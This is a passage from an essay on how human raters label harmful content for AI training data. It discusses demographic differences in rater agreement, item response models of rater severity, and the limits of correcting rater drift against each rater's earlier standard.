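precision at *s* = share of the images given score *s* that the reference marks as unsafe

If a group's scores follow the reference, this share should rise with each step up the scale. When the trained raters were the reference, it didn't rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3 for East Asian raters. Groups of Latinx and East Asian raters ranked lowest on this measure, though they were about as good as others at separating safe from unsafe images overall. When the rest of the crowd was the reference, groups of Black raters ranked lowest on both measures.

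So which raters look worst depends on whom the company compares them with. If the company had kept only the raters who agreed most with the crowd, it would have lost a disproportionate number of Black raters, even though their scores followed the written guidelines better than those of some other groups. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's average may not capture harm as historically marginalised groups see it, and that the guidelines may cover such harm better. They warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

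They also object to item response models, which include the Rasch model, because these put everyone's perceptions on a single scale and treat whatever doesn't fit as error. Kennedy and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They call a rater's severity a "perspective" and argue that raters don't have to agree as long as each is consistent. They also give each rater's severity to the program that predicts hate speech, so that it can learn how raters with different standards would answer.

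But a single number can represent only a general tendency to be strict or lenient. A rater who is strict about insults to their own religion and lenient about everything else may be consistent, yet the model would fit their labels poorly, and a programme that removes raters for poor fit could remove them. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of four datasets of harmful language, suggests that such cases matter, because raters' attitudes to the particular item may explain more of the variation in their labels than broad categories such as gender do. Filtering out inconsistent raters can also change results substantially, as the PluriHarms data showed.

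### Correcting only the change

A company can answer this objection, at least for drift, by correcting only changes in a rater's labels and leaving stable differences between raters alone. A stable difference may reflect the raters' values, but a change in one rater under a fixed policy needs another explanation. Suppose that in January, rater A flags 60 of 100 borderline responses and rater B flags 40. In March, A again flags 60 of them, but B flags only 30. The company can leave A's labels as they are and adjust B's March labels back towards 40, B's own earlier standard, instead of towards the January average of 50.

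This works well when drift comes from fatigue, changes in prevalence or misread instructions, since none of these reflects a rater's considered view. It is less convincing in other situations.

A rater's labels may change because the rater has learned something. If B discovers in February that a harmless-looking phrase is a coded slur, B will flag more responses in March, and the March labels will be better. Adjusting them to match B's January standard would bring back the earlier errors. The expert labels may also need updating if the experts didn't know about the slur when they made them.

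The earlier standard may also be a poor baseline. In the classroom study, raters changed most during their first days of scoring. A company that treats a new rater's first week as that person's true perspective would preserve a beginner's mistakes and treat later improvement as drift to be corrected.

A change in the mix of content can make a rater seem to drift even when their standards stay the same. Suppose a rater flags 30% of borderline responses about religion and 10% of other borderline responses. If religion grows from 20% to 60% of the queue, the rater's overall flag rate rises from 14% to 22%. Measuring drift on a fixed set of responses avoids this mistake, but only if the set covers the subjects on which raters differ.

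Correcting each rater's drift also does not account for changes in who is in the pool. If most of the older raters leave and younger ones replace them, the labels will reflect different views even though no individual rater has drifted. Putting everyone on one severity scale would hide that shift. When the aim is to represent a population, it is better to keep the raters' own scores and weight each group by its share of that population.

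Feedback can itself cause drift. Raters whose supervisors keep telling them that they flag more than their colleagues may abandon a stable view under pressure. As with exam raters, it is safer to compare raters with expert labels than with the group average, although experts with similar backgrounds can overlook the same problems.

The reply is weakest when there is no fixed policy to apply. If a company asks people what they personally find harmful, a change of mind is a legitimate answer, and public attitudes may have changed in the same direction. To find out whether raters stand by the change, the company could show them responses that they labelled differently in January and March, without saying which label came first, and ask which label they now prefer and why. A rater who explains the new label has probably changed their mind, while one who returns to the old label may have drifted.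 Because people are good at inventing reasons for their past choices, the company should also ask newly recruited raters from the same groups to label the same responses. If the new raters share the March view, there is less reason to think that the rating work caused the change.
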